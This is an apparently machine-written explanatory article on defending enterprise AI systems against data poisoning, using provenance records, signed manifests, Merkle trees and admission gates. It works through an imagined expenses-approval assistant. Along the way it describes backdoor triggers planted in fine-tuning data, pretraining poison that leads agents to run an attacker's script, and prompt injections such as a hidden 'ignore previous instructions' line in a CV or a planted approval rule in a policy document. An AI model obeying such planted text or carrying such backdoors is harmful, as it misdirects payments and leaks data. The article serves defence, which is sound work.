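# Protecting enterprise AI systems from poisoned data: provenance, fine-tuning and retrieval controls, and the separation of data, instructions and actions

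## How poisoned data reaches a company's AI system

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Its predictions depend on its weights, the numbers set during training, and its context, the text it is given for the current task. Companies change the weights by training models further on records of past work, and add to the context by letting models read internal documents. They also connect models to software that sends messages or moves money. In data poisoning, an attacker adds or changes data so that a model trained on it, or reading it, behaves as the attacker wants. The data might be a web page, an old support ticket or one line in a travel policy.

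Defences against poisoned data fall into three groups. Provenance statements record where data came from and what was done to it, when and by whom, in a form others can check. Fine-tuning and retrieval controls limit what a model is trained on and what it can retrieve. Separation designs prevent untrusted text from being treated as an instruction or triggering an action. Which defence helps depends mostly on where the poisoned data entered the system.

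### What a company builds

Almost every company starts from a base model trained by someone else, largely on text from the public web. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the usual sequence as defining the problem, choosing a model, adapting it, testing it and building it into an application. A company that pays for access to a model on the supplier's machines sees only the model's inputs and outputs. If it instead downloads the weights and runs the model itself, it has a very large file of numbers that nobody can check for tampering simply by reading it.

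Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, typically requests paired with good replies. It changes the model's weights, and the change lasts until someone trains the model again or restores an older copy.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) does not change the model's weights. The system fetches passages relevant to a question from an indexed document collection, called the retrieval store, and gives them to the model along with the question. Many systems find these passages using embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed from text so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The system computes an embedding for each passage in advance and one for the question when it arrives, then fetches the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. This comparison measures only similarity to the question, so a passage can rank first even if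 it is false, out of date or written by someone who had no authority to write it.

A tool call is a model's request for software to carry out an action, such as sending an email or making a payment. The model only produces text that names the tool and fills in the details; ordinary software reads that text and performs the action. An agent is a system that repeats this cycle, adding each result to the context before the next step.

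Few companies use all of these parts. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed the teams behind 20 agents in production or pilot use. Seventeen of the agents ran on closed models, and 14 used models that the team had not fine-tuned. In the researchers' wider survey, 69% of deployed agents retrieved confidential data. The exact shares deserve little weight because the sample leans towards the researchers' own contacts and the Americas, and data collection ended in November 2025. Still, the findings suggest that for many companies, the training data at risk of poisoning belongs to a supplier, while the documents at risk are their own.

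### An expenses assistant

Suppose a company's employees claim travel costs through an AI assistant. The company downloaded a base model and fine-tuned it on several thousand past support tickets, each containing an employee's question and the finance team's reply. When a claim comes in, the assistant reads it and the attached receipts, retrieves the relevant passages from the company's policy documents, and decides whether to approve the claim. It has tools to look up employee records and approve payments.

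Products much like this are on sale. The spending-management company Ramp has an agent that can automatically approve expenses that clearly fall within a customer's written policy, according to Ramp's *Use Policy Agent for approvals*. It sends cases it cannot settle with confidence to a person (*Policy Agent Overview*). New customers upload their policy as a PDF, and the agents learn from users' actions and feedback, according to Accounting Today's *Ramp releases AI agents for expense approvals, analytics*. Oracle has a rival product, described in its *What's Expenses Agent and what problem does it solve?*. Employees forward a receipt, and the software extracts the details, matches them to a card charge and flags only what looks like a real exception.

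The imagined assistant is more exposed than most real agents. Several teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed kept their agents read-only or had a person approve critical steps.

### Weights, context and action

Poisoned data changes the weights when it gets into a training set. Suppose forty of the old tickets mention a "Larkfield offsite", and in each one the reply approves the claim without a receipt. A model trained on them may learn to approve any claim containing those two words while handling every other claim correctly. This would be a backdoor, which is behaviour learned from poisoned training data that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Ordinary testing will probably miss it because testers are unlikely to type the trigger. Deleting the forty tickets after training does not change the weights. An attacker may not need many documents. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs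 Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reported that about 250 can be enough for a backdoor.

Other poisoned data affects the assistant only through its context. For example, someone might change the dinner limit in the travel policy from €40 to €400. The assistant retrieves the passage, applies it correctly, and accepts an expense claim it should have refused. Restoring the document corrects later answers, but by then the false limit may have affected hundreds of decisions.

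Poisoned data causes harm through an action when software carries out a request from the model. The software sends a payment without anyone having to be misled, whereas a wrong answer about dinner limits does harm only if someone believes it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), a blog post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, puts the possible damage at the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. For the expenses assistant, that covers every payment it can approve.

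An action can originate in the context, as when a line in a receipt leads the assistant to approve it, or in weights that were poisoned as early as pretraining. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text, 0.1% of which was poison. They then trained the models, using only clean data, to act as agents that run commands on a computer. The most effective poison was ordinary-looking documents, such as notes on a software change, which stated that file paths containing a certain company's name require a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's address.

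The backdoor survived the clean training. Hu and colleagues gave the largest agent 32 tries at each test request containing such a path, and it issued the attacker's command at least once for 92.7% of the requests. This figure is an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the attacker's intended result, and allowing 32 tries per request raises it. The rate for the smallest model, with 0.6 billion weights, was 13.1%, so the attack worked better on larger models. Without the trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and the poisoned models scored within a point of clean ones on general benchmarks. A poisoning rate of 0.1% still comes to 100 million tokens, a lot of text for an outsider to plant, though the largest model showed some effect even at one part in 200,000.

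Text that a model reads during a task can later affect a model's weights, because developers increasingly create training examples by recording a strong model as it carries out tasks. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) planted hidden instructions in the web pages and tool results that the strong model would read, without touching the training set directly. The strong model followed the instructions, and a smaller model fine-tuned on the recordings learned to leak user data whenever the same trigger appeared. In a simulated retail setting, 200 of roughly 4,000 recordings were poisoned. The expenses assistant would be vulnerable to the same attack if the company fine-tuned next year's version on this year's approvals.

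### Poisoning and prompt injection

In a prompt injection, a model reads text in a document or other material and follows it as if it were an instruction from its user or operator. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview. This can work because, as Vassilev and colleagues explain, instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. The recruiter's request and the candidate's sentence are both text in the model's context, and current models enforce no security boundary between them.

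Sources use the word "poisoning" differently. Vassilev and colleagues use it only for interference with training, and classify poisoning a RAG system's documents as a technique of indirect prompt injection, which is injection through material that a third party controls. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, also includes tampering with the data used for embeddings. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, object to using the word without saying what is poisoned, because the target may be anything from web text to a tool's description, and the remedies differ.

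Poisoning describes what someone did to the data, while injection describes how the text affects the model, so one attack can be both. The €400 dinner limit is poisoning without injection, because the sentence gives no orders and the assistant goes wrong by trusting a false fact. If someone adds a line to the same policy document saying that assistants must approve all claims from cost centre 4410 without further checks, the document is poisoned because someone has altered the store. It also contains a prompt injection, because the harm comes from the model obeying the line. A hidden command in a single receipt, which the assistant reads once and the company never reuses, is also a prompt injection. The broad definition of poisoning could include it, but the word is more useful for data that a company stores or trains on.

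A filter that looks for commands in documents might catch the line about cost centre 4410, but it will not catch a false number, which contains no command. A design that keeps retrieved text from ever acting as an instruction does not protect against false numbers either.

### Who can write to what

Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers by what they control: training data, the model itself, outside resources the model will read, or only the queries sent to it. For a company, it is often easier to start with people and ask what each of them can write to.

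A member of the public, who has no account at the company, can publish web pages that the supplier of a base model may collect, and can send things that the assistant will read, such as an invoice or a hotel receipt. They cannot open the retrieval store, edit the fine-tuning set or call the payment tool, but what they send may later become training data, as when a hotel's email is pasted into a support ticket that is used for training the next year. If a model learns from user feedback, an ordinary user can also influence its weights. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that one user without special access, using only prompts and up or down votes, could plant false facts and insecure coding habits in a model for everybody who used it. Some outsiders already try milder versions of this for profit. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* reports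 that Microsoft researchers found 50 attempts, by 31 companies, to put promotional instructions into the memory that AI assistants keep between conversations.

Suppliers provide things that the company installs or trains on, such as a base model, a dataset or a tool connector. A dishonest supplier, or an intruder in an honest supplier's systems, can alter these however they like before delivery. Contractors who write or label fine-tuning examples are also suppliers, and *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* raises the possibility that attackers infiltrate them. A supplier of downloaded weights cannot read the company's documents or choose how the company fine-tunes the model afterwards. A backdoor in those weights therefore has to survive training that the attacker cannot foresee, and experiments by Boisvert and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues show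 that this is possible. A supplier that hosts the model has more control because it can change the model at any time and every prompt passes through its machines.

An insider is an attacker who has valid credentials or has taken over a valid account. What an insider can change depends on the account. An ordinary employee can file claims and open tickets but cannot edit the travel policy. A policy editor can rewrite the limits but has no access to the training files. An engineer who runs the fine-tuning may have access to nearly everything except the supplier's original training data. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend separation of duties, audit logs and approval workflows against insiders, all of which long predate language models. Provenance statements help less against insiders than against other attackers, because a bad edit by an authorised editor has a genuine record.

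### Where data enters the expenses assistant

Data enters the assistant at eight points.

| Entry point | Who could poison it | What it can change | Defences that act there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, and the model that computes embeddings | Supplier; the public, through web text | Weights | Provenance statements; tests before release |
| Past support tickets used for fine-tuning | Employees; contractors; outsiders whose emails staff pasted in | Weights | Provenance statements; fine-tuning controls |
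| Corrections and votes, if the company trains on them | Any user of the assistant | Weights | Fine-tuning controls |
| Policy documents in the retrieval store | Insiders with editing rights; outside authors of imported documents | Context | Provenance statements; retrieval controls |
| Standing instructions that the company gives the model | Insiders who manage the system | Context | Provenance statements |
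| Claims, messages and receipts | Employees; hotels, shops and other outsiders | Context | Separation of data, instructions and actions |
| Tool descriptions and the results that tools return | Suppliers; insiders; anyone who can write to the underlying records | Context | Provenance statements for descriptions; separation for results |
| Notes the assistant keeps from earlier conversations | Anyone whose text it has read | Context, in later conversations | Controls on memory; separation |

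Claims and receipts are the hardest of these to control on arrival, because the company has to accept them from strangers and a taxi receipt rarely has a signature anyone could check. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang propose that untrusted text may supply evidence or a draft but should not by itself authorise an action. Software outside the model decides whether to authorise it.

All eight entry points can lead to the payment tool, so a check there can stop many attacks. If the software confirms that the amount matches the claim and that the bank account belongs to the employee, it will stop a diverted payment whether the cause was a poisoned ticket or a hidden line in a receipt. But it will still allow payment for the €400 dinner if it looks up the limit in the same edited policy.

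## What a provenance statement should contain

Before training a model or indexing a document, a company can use a provenance statement to check that the data it has is the data described. After discovering an attack, it can use the statement to find and remove other data that came from the same source or passed through the same account. Both uses depend on details that a widely used format for describing machine-learning datasets leaves optional.

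### Entities, activities and agents

The usual vocabulary for provenance comes from *PROV DM*, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard that describes the history of data in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is anything whose history someone wants to describe, such as a file or a web page. An activity uses or produces entities, as when a script removes duplicates from a file. An agent is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for an entity or activity.

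PROV connects entities, activities and agents through named relations. Suppose an engineer runs a script that cleans the raw export of the expenses assistant's support tickets. The cleaning run "used" the raw export, and the clean file "wasGeneratedBy" the run and "wasDerivedFrom" the export. The run "wasAssociatedWith" the engineer, who "actedOnBehalfOf" the finance department. Anyone who follows these relations back from a training file will reach every recorded source and processing step.

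An entity has some fixed aspects. In W3C's example, a car that someone drives from Boston to Cambridge can count as two entities, one in each city. Versions 13 and 14 of a travel policy are likewise two entities with different histories, so a statement about "the travel policy" is too vague to check.

Derivation needs more care because PROV has no rule for deciding when one thing influenced another, and whoever writes the record must decide. For example, if an artist mixes paint that never reaches the canvas, W3C would not normally call the painting a derivation of that paint. To guard against poisoning, it is safer to record every input a step used, because nobody can know in advance which one will matter.

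PROV can record separate histories for a collection and each of its members. It can also describe the origin of a provenance record, including who wrote it and when. W3C released the standard in 2013, and its users include the Gazette in the UK, according to W3C's *The PROV-JSONLD Serialization*. PROV is meant for any subject, so it has no special terms for training examples or labels.

### Croissant 1.1

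The *Croissant Format Specification* (version 1.1, 2026), from the industry consortium MLCommons, recommends PROV for machine-learning data. Croissant is a software-readable format for describing datasets. The specification gives examples of PROV at several levels of detail. One records that a whole dataset, a distorted version of the image collection ImageNet, was derived from the original. Another gives a single file's crawl date and the organisation responsible for the crawl. A third attributes a column of labels to the program that generated them, and the most detailed links each label to the person who wrote it.

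None of this provenance is compulsory. Croissant requires a name, description, licence, web address, creator, publication date and list of files, plus some technical declarations. It recommends, but does not require, a version number and a digest, which is a short value that a hash function computes from a file and that changes if the file changes. MLCommons "strongly" recommends digests for versioned datasets, but some examples in the specification have values labelled as SHA-256 digests that are too short to be valid. A program that checked files against these values would reject every file.

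For "live" datasets, which keep growing, Croissant advises against giving a digest for a file that is still changing, and against raising the version number when new data arrives in the same format. This makes sense for share prices updated hourly, where a digest would be out of date almost at once. But it leaves a gap for support tickets, because an attacker could add tickets to the current file without causing a mismatch in the version or digest. MLCommons also describes a way to close this gap, which is to write each day's data once, to a new file with its own digest.

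Hugging Face and Kaggle, two large repositories, embed Croissant metadata in their datasets, and MLCommons put uptake at 700,000 datasets when it announced version 1.1. That figure counts Croissant metadata of any kind, so it does not show how many datasets have provenance records. MLCommons names Common Crawl, which publishes large archives of web pages, as an adopter of version 1.1. It also calls Croissant an "active enforcer of data governance", which seems too strong. The specification lets recipients decide how to interpret PROV terms, so a description cannot block any use of the data unless the recipient's software acts on it.

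### Fields for compliance and fields for security

The Data & Trust Alliance, an industry group, proposed in *Data and Trust Alliance Release* (2023) that every dataset carry a unique metadata identifier and information in eight areas: source, legal rights, privacy and protection, generation date, data type, generation method, intended use and restrictions, and lineage. Bobbitt's later list in *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI* combines data type with generation method and separates intended use from restrictions.

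Companies should expect the fields to change, because OASIS, the standards body turning the proposal into a formal standard, does not appear to have approved a final version. OASIS's *Technical Committee Charter* set a target of publication by late 2025, but the first public draft is dated 7 May 2026. Lisa Bobbitt, a Cisco engineer who co-chairs the committee, put the draft to its eight voting members, and six voted yes (Bobbitt, 2026, *OASIS DPS TC approval needed for Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0*). The public could comment until 12 June (OASIS, 2026, *Invitation to comment on DPS TC's Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01*), after which the committee planned to report how it had resolved the comments (Hagen, 2026, *Receipt of dps-prov-meta-0-1-csdpr-01 feedback from Thomas Schmidt*). Another scheme may follow, as NISO (2026), a US standards body for information services, has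 announced plans for a metadata model covering provenance and attribution in AI systems.

Bobbitt's list of baseline information for the standard includes a title, identifier, issuer, source, dates, format, privacy level, storage and processing locations, and licence, but not a digest of the data. The omission fits the standard's main purpose of helping companies establish whether they may use a dataset. IBM tested the Alliance's standards in its process for clearing data for use, and the OASIS charter reports that clearance time fell by 58% for third-party data and 62% for IBM's own. Faster clearance is a good reason to adopt the standards, but it is not evidence that the records help anyone find poisoned data. The charter also excludes tags for misinformation.

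The committee has had difficulty grouping the fields. In OASIS's *Help in resolving comment on source/provenance/use on PR#20* (2025), a member relayed a reviewer's question about why "provenance" and "source" were separate. Sorting the fields by what they help with after an attack is more useful to a defender.

| Field | Use against poisoned data | Place in the standards |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version, with a digest of each file | Shows whether the data in hand is the data described | Croissant recommends both |
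| Original source | Finds other data from a source that proves hostile | Alliance: source; PROV: derivation and attribution |
| Collection time | Narrows the search to the period when an attacker had access | Alliance: generation date; PROV: times of activities |
| Transformations, and who ran them | Helps locate the step where bad data appeared | Alliance: lineage; PROV: activities and agents |
| Generation method | Picks out examples that a model wrote | Alliance: generation method |
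| Who could write to the data | Gives investigators a list of accounts to examine | Not among the Alliance's areas or PROV's core relations |
| Licence, intended use, restrictions | Little | Alliance: legal rights, intended use and restrictions; Croissant requires a licence |
| Privacy level | Little, though it affects who may examine the data | Alliance: privacy and protection |

A provenance statement should record how the data was generated, including whether a model wrote it. The attack by Boisvert and colleagues spread through recordings of a strong model's work, and a company that had marked those recordings as model-written could at least have found them all.

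The missing field for write access is a bigger problem. PROV's relation names are in the past tense because they describe what happened, not what could happen. A record may correctly show that a script wrote a file at 02:00, while three administrators could have changed the file at 02:10 without leaving a trace in the record. PROV and Croissant both accept extra terms, so a company can add a list of accounts with write access.

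### Dataset, document or record

Suppose the company learns that someone used a contractor's stolen login in November to write replies for the ticket dataset. If its only provenance statement covers the whole dataset, it cannot tell which tickets to distrust, so it can either discard them all or go back to an older version, if it kept one. With a statement for each monthly file, it can discard November's file and keep the rest. With a statement for each ticket, it can remove only the tickets whose replies came from that login. If the statement also covers the question and the reply separately, as Croissant's most detailed example would allow, the company can keep the employees' questions and have the finance team write new replies.

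The same choice arises in a retrieval store, where the natural unit is usually the document. If each document has its own provenance statement, the company can withdraw a single policy without rebuilding the whole store, which is its only option when one statement covers everything.

The OASIS charter proposes tags for databases, tables and columns. Poisoned data usually sits in particular rows, so column tags are poorly suited to removing it. A tag on a column of replies could show that finance staff and contractors wrote them, but not which ones a particular contractor wrote.

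Record-level statements usually take up little storage. At 500 bytes each, statements for 6,000 tickets would take up 3 megabytes. Keeping each statement attached to its record is harder, because scripts merge, split and rewrite the text. If a model condenses ten tickets into one training example, that example needs links to all ten. Statements can also reveal personal details. Croissant's example stores each annotator's gender and age as well as an identifier. An investigator needs only the identifier, and the company can keep the list matching identifiers to names separately.

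Even complete record-level statements help a company find bad records only if those records have something in common. Forty tickets from one account are easy to pull out once the company suspects that account. If the attacker used forty accounts over two years, the company would have to find the tickets by their text.

### Two statements for the ticket dataset

Below are a weak and a strong statement for the expenses assistant's training tickets, with invented details.

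| | Weak statement | Strong statement |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Expenses support tickets, March 2026 | Version 2.3.0; 6,212 tickets in 24 monthly files, January 2024 to December 2025; a SHA-256 digest for each file |
| Source | Finance helpdesk | "Travel and expenses" queue; employees typed 5,480 tickets into a form, and 732 came from forwarded emails |
| Time | Published 6 March 2026 | Export ran on 1 March 2026, 02:00 to 02:40 UTC; creation and last-edit times for every ticket |
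| Processing | Cleaned for training | Export of 6,600 tickets; removal of names and bank details (script 1.8); removal of 388 duplicates; contractors' rewriting of 900 replies; digests before and after each step |
| People | Finance Operations | The account behind each step; 14 finance staff could edit open tickets, 3 administrators any ticket, and 2 engineers the exported files |
| Each ticket | No information | Ticket number; accounts of the author, the replier and the last editor; form or email; contractor's identifier, if any |
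| Rights | Internal use only | Internal use only; contains redacted personal data |

Adding a web address and a file name would give the weak statement all the descriptive information that Croissant requires. The statement would still be nearly useless against the forty "Larkfield offsite" tickets, which teach the model to approve claims without a receipt.

A provenance statement should first identify the exact data it covers. If someone added the forty tickets one day after publication, "Expenses support tickets, March 2026" would describe the altered file as well as the original. With the strong statement, the digests would no longer match, and a count would give 6,252 tickets instead of 6,212. Neither check helps if the tickets were poisoned in the helpdesk before the export, because the company would have computed its digests from poisoned files.

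For that earlier kind of poisoning, the source and times are more useful. If the forty tickets all arrived by email, the investigators can read the 732 emailed tickets closely and leave the other 5,480 for later. From the last-edit times, they might find a May 2024 ticket whose reply changed in February 2026, which would be odd for a claim that finance settled long ago.

The processing details help show where a change happened. If a Larkfield reply requires a receipt in the export but waives that requirement in the final files, someone altered it during cleaning or rewriting. The company can find this out only if it kept the intermediate files, because a digest can show that a file has changed but not which words changed.

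The entry for people lists those who acted on the data separately from those who could have. The engineer's account that ran the export is an obvious place to start, but an administrator who edits the helpdesk's database directly may leave no edit time or name on the ticket. The strong statement includes the three administrators, so an investigator at least knows to ask them.

The details recorded for each ticket determine how much data the company must discard. If one account was the last editor of all forty tickets and touched no others, the company can remove them and retrain on the remaining 6,172. With the weak statement, it would have to search for the trigger phrase, which it may not know, or discard the whole dataset.

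The extra wording about rights matters to the company's lawyers but does nothing against poisoning. The strong statement is still vulnerable because anyone who can edit both the tickets and the statement can make them agree, unless someone has signed the statement or stored a copy where that person can't change it.

### A policy document

A weak statement for the travel policy might read "Travel policy, owner Finance, updated May 2026". A strong one would identify the document as version 14, give its digest, and link it to version 13 and that version's digest. It would also record that a named editor's account made the change at 09:12 on 4 May, that nobody approved the change, and that five accounts can edit the policy. It would then show that the system copied the new version into the retrieval store at 09:30 as passages 112 to 131.

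The link to version 13 lets the company compare the two versions, which makes a dinner limit that rises from €40 to €400 easy to spot. Version 13 is also the copy to restore. The missing approver's name is a reason to examine the edit even if the account had permission to make it. The time of copying marks the start of the period in which the assistant could have used the false limit, so the company knows which decisions to review.

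The passage numbers are easy to forget. A retrieval store usually holds a document as separate passages, so restoring the original file may leave the bad passage in the index. If each passage carries the document's identifier and version, the company can delete everything that came from version 14. If each carries only the title, a search will return old and new passages together, and the only difference between them will be the number that the attacker changed.

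## How signatures and admission gates make provenance checkable

A digital signature makes it much harder for an attacker to alter data and its provenance statement together, because only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature. If the company checks the signature just before using the data, rewriting the statement to match the altered data is not enough.

### From files to a signed manifest

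The engineer who publishes version 2.3.0 of the ticket dataset runs each of its 24 monthly files through a hash function such as SHA-256, which produces a 32-byte digest whatever the size of the file. A good hash function makes it infeasible to find two inputs with the same digest, but researchers have found such pairs for SHA-1, an older function. An insider who prepared a clean file and a poisoned one with the same digest could get the first approved and then use the second. *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from C2PA, a coalition that writes provenance standards for media, labels one digest in an example as SHA-1.

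The engineer next builds a manifest, which lists each file and its digest. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends a single signed manifest for the whole collection. If each file had its own signature, someone could combine January's file from one version with February's from another, and every signature would still be valid.

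A signature covers exact bytes, but two programs may write the same manifest with different spacing or in a different order. The engineer's software therefore converts the manifest to a canonical form, which allows only one way to write it, and signs those bytes with the engineer's private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Unless the signature scheme is broken, nobody without the private key can produce a valid signature for a changed manifest. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from security agencies in the US, UK, Australia and New Zealand, recommends using signature schemes that resist quantum computers and having whoever revises a dataset sign the revision.

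Before training, the company's software looks up who signed the manifest and checks whether company policy accepts that signer for this kind of data. It verifies the signature, recomputes the digest of every file on disk and compares each digest with the one in the manifest. In CoSAI's scheme, a single mismatch makes the whole set invalid.

Checking the listed digests can still miss an extra file. If an attacker adds a twenty-fifth file containing forty poisoned tickets, the 24 listed digests all match, and a training script that loads everything in the folder will load the poisoned tickets too. The software should therefore reject any file that the manifest does not list. CoSAI suggests this check for model distribution hubs, and it makes as much sense for a training folder.

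CoSAI advises producers to sign as early as possible and users to verify as late as possible, because changes made before signing or after verification go unnoticed. Verifying late and often takes time. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, report that hashing GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion weights, took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. Their software hashes on the graphics chips that run the model, and was up to 269 times faster for models and 180 times faster for datasets. An ordinary computer can hash a few thousand text tickets in under a second without this software.

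### Checking part of a very large dataset

Someone investigating a single document should not have to hash a billion others, and may not even have them. A Merkle tree, which is a tree of digests, avoids the problem. The software computes a digest for each record, joins neighbouring digests in pairs and hashes each pair. It then pairs and hashes the results, and continues until one digest, the root, is left. For four records with digests h₁ to h₄, and a hash function H:

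h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂)  h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)  root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

The publisher signs the root. To check the third record, a verifier needs only the record, h₄ and h₁₂. The verifier hashes the record to get h₃, combines that with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines the result with h₁₂, and compares the answer with the signed root. If anyone has changed the record, the two will differ.

The verifier needs about log₂ n extra digests for n records (*Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, 2026). That is 13 digests, or 416 bytes, for the 6,212 tickets, and 30 digests for a billion documents.

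Checking some records does not verify the rest. If an attacker replaced 40 of the 6,212 tickets after the engineer signed the root, a verifier who checked 100 tickets at random would have only about a 48% chance of picking a replaced one. Recomputing the root from all the tickets would reveal the change with certainty, so a company with a small dataset has no reason to sample.

Partial checks are more useful during training, when software reads the data in small batches. Stokes, England and Kane (2021), in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, designed a manifest system called VAMP that can store a digest for each batch. The training software can then check a batch every time it uses one. But engineers often try several batch sizes, and each size needs its own set of digests.

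Gan and Ghodsi also implement lattice hashing, which adds the digests of the records together instead of arranging them in a tree. For two sets of records A and B with nothing in common,

LtHash(A ∪ B) = LtHash(A) + LtHash(B)

If the company later removes forty suspect tickets, it can subtract their share from the old digest without hashing the other 6,172 again.

### Who is making the claim

A valid signature shows that someone with a particular key signed particular bytes. It does not show what the signer was claiming or why anyone should believe it. CoSAI addresses this with the claimant model, in which producers publish attestations and the people who use the data or model decide whose attestations to accept. CoSAI distinguishes three kinds of claim, all ending with the words "as attested by identity A".

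| Kind of claim | CoSAI's form, for a model | The same kind of claim for the ticket dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Model X has this digest | Version 2.3.0 has this root digest, as attested by the engineer who published it |
| Provenance | Process P produced model X from inputs I | Script 1.8 produced these files from the export of 1 March, as attested by the data platform |
| Property | Model X has property P, such as a test score | These files contain no bank details, as attested by the privacy team |

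The closing words record who is responsible for the statement. If the privacy team's claim proves false, the company can stop relying on that team's attestations and recheck everything else the team signed. A company can also trust a signer for only one kind of claim. It is reasonable to trust a supplier's signature on the digest of its own dataset, because only the supplier can say which files it meant to release. A claim that the dataset is free of poison is more credible from an independent tester than from the supplier, and CoSAI allows other parties to add claims.

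### What the existing formats cover

Several formats divide this work. In-toto defines the basic structure of an attestation, with a "subject" that identifies files by digest and a "predicate" that contains the claim. Sigstore handles the signer's identity. The signer logs in through an existing account and receives a short-lived certificate, and a public log records the signature. This leaves no long-lived key to steal, though anyone who takes over the account can sign as its owner.

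OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) builds on both. In *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues describe a separate signature file that lists every file in a model bundle with its digest. Signers can use Sigstore or ordinary keys and certificates. According to CoSAI, every model that NVIDIA has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 has an OMS signature.

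SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades the process that produced a piece of software. At Build Level 1, a record of the process exists, but anyone can forge it. At Level 2, a hosted build platform generates and signs the record. At Level 3, the platform also isolates builds from one another and prevents user-defined build steps from accessing the signing key. Version 1.2 (SLSA, 2025) added a second track for how people write, review and manage source code.

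C2PA, which began with photographs and video, uses manifests that list "ingredients", so a fine-tuned model's manifest can name both the base model and the fine-tuning dataset. VAMP did much the same earlier, with each file's manifest pointing to the manifests of its sources. VAMP also writes to a shared ledger, which preserves the order of publication. A signature alone cannot do that reliably, because a dishonest signer can backdate it.

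A machine-learning bill of materials is an inventory of the models, datasets and software in a system. SLSA's documentation compares a software bill of materials to the ingredient label on food, and SLSA itself to the safety rules that make the label believable. C2PA points out that SPDX 2.3 files, a common inventory format, are unsigned, so an attacker can change the digests inside them.

| Format | Models | Datasets |
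|---|---|---|
| In-toto | Any file with a digest | Any file with a digest, but users must choose the fields |
| Sigstore | Signs any attestation | Signs any attestation |
| OMS | Main purpose | Can list dataset files in a model's bundle; separate dataset signing still planned in July 2026 |
| SLSA | Can record how a build platform produced a file | Can record a cleaning script's run, but has no levels for collecting or labelling data |
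| C2PA | Weights, structure and ingredients | Separate manifest files; lists of digests for training, test and evaluation data |
| Bill of materials | Lists them | Lists them, if whoever compiles it knows them |

Dataset signing lags behind model signing mostly because it lacks agreed labels and tools. In OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026), Maruseac explains that the OMS software treats a model as a folder of files, so it would work on datasets almost unchanged. A company could already use it to sign its ticket folder, but the attestation would describe the folder as a model.

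Bills of materials also lack a reliable way to compare training datasets, which Trail of Bits' *Datasig* (2025) tries to provide. A digest can only show whether two datasets are identical. Datasig computes a fingerprint of 400 hash values that software can use to estimate how much two datasets overlap, with an error of about 5%. In a test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images, it estimated a 52.5% overlap when the true figure was 50%. This could help find models trained on much the same data as a compromised one. It would not reveal the forty added tickets, because the clean and poisoned datasets overlap by 99.4% and the difference is far smaller than the error.

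The number of attestations is becoming a problem too. An OMS file holds one claim, so a model that has gone through many transformations may come with tens of files. The OMS developers are considering a single file with one signature per line, but Maruseac notes that someone could delete a line. If an attacker deleted the line recording that a model came from a distrusted dataset, the remaining signatures would still verify.

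### An admission gate

A missing attestation hinders an attacker only if the company refuses data or models that arrive without one. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose an admission gate for this purpose. It checks the claims that come with each item before the item enters an environment where the company trains, fine-tunes or runs models.

Their training claims describe how the item came to exist:

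- the datasets used, with versions, digests and the rules for sampling from them
- the training scripts and their configuration
- the software environment and library versions
- the training settings, including the random seeds
- the type of chip and its supporting software
- the start and end times, a checksum of the logs, and the digests of the outputs

Separate release claims cover how to use the item safely, including the file format, any code packaged with the weights, scan results and the permissions the model needs. Each training claim is a signed in-toto attestation tied to the item's digest, so nobody can reuse it for a different model with the same file name.

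The gate verifies the signatures, scans the files and applies the company's policy, then allows, quarantines or blocks the item. It records every decision for auditors. When evidence is missing, the gate quarantines the item. In the paper's walkthrough, a team downloads a model from a public hub. The model has no signing identity, and its file format can run code as it loads. The gate quarantines it and lists ways to resolve the problem, such as repackaging the model in a safer format or obtaining a signature. If the company also has a sandbox, staff can load the model there, and the gate would block the model if it made an unexpected network connection.

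Quarantine seems the right response to missing evidence, since most unsigned data is presumably harmless and somebody may need it. But while dataset signing remains rare, a strict gate would hold back a large share of outside data and create more work for staff, who might approve exceptions under pressure without looking closely.

Tan and colleagues present a design but no measured results. They plan to test it on a compromised software package, malicious files from Hugging Face and models with known backdoors, and to measure delays, exceptions and false positives. They plan to measure coverage as the share of attack steps at which at least one policy "fires". A gate that quarantined everything would get a perfect score, so the false-positive rate will matter at least as much. The researchers also accept that scanning files cannot reliably find subtle backdoors. A model trained on the "Larkfield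 offsite" tickets could arrive with complete, accurate claims and pass the gate.

### Trusted hardware and transparency logs

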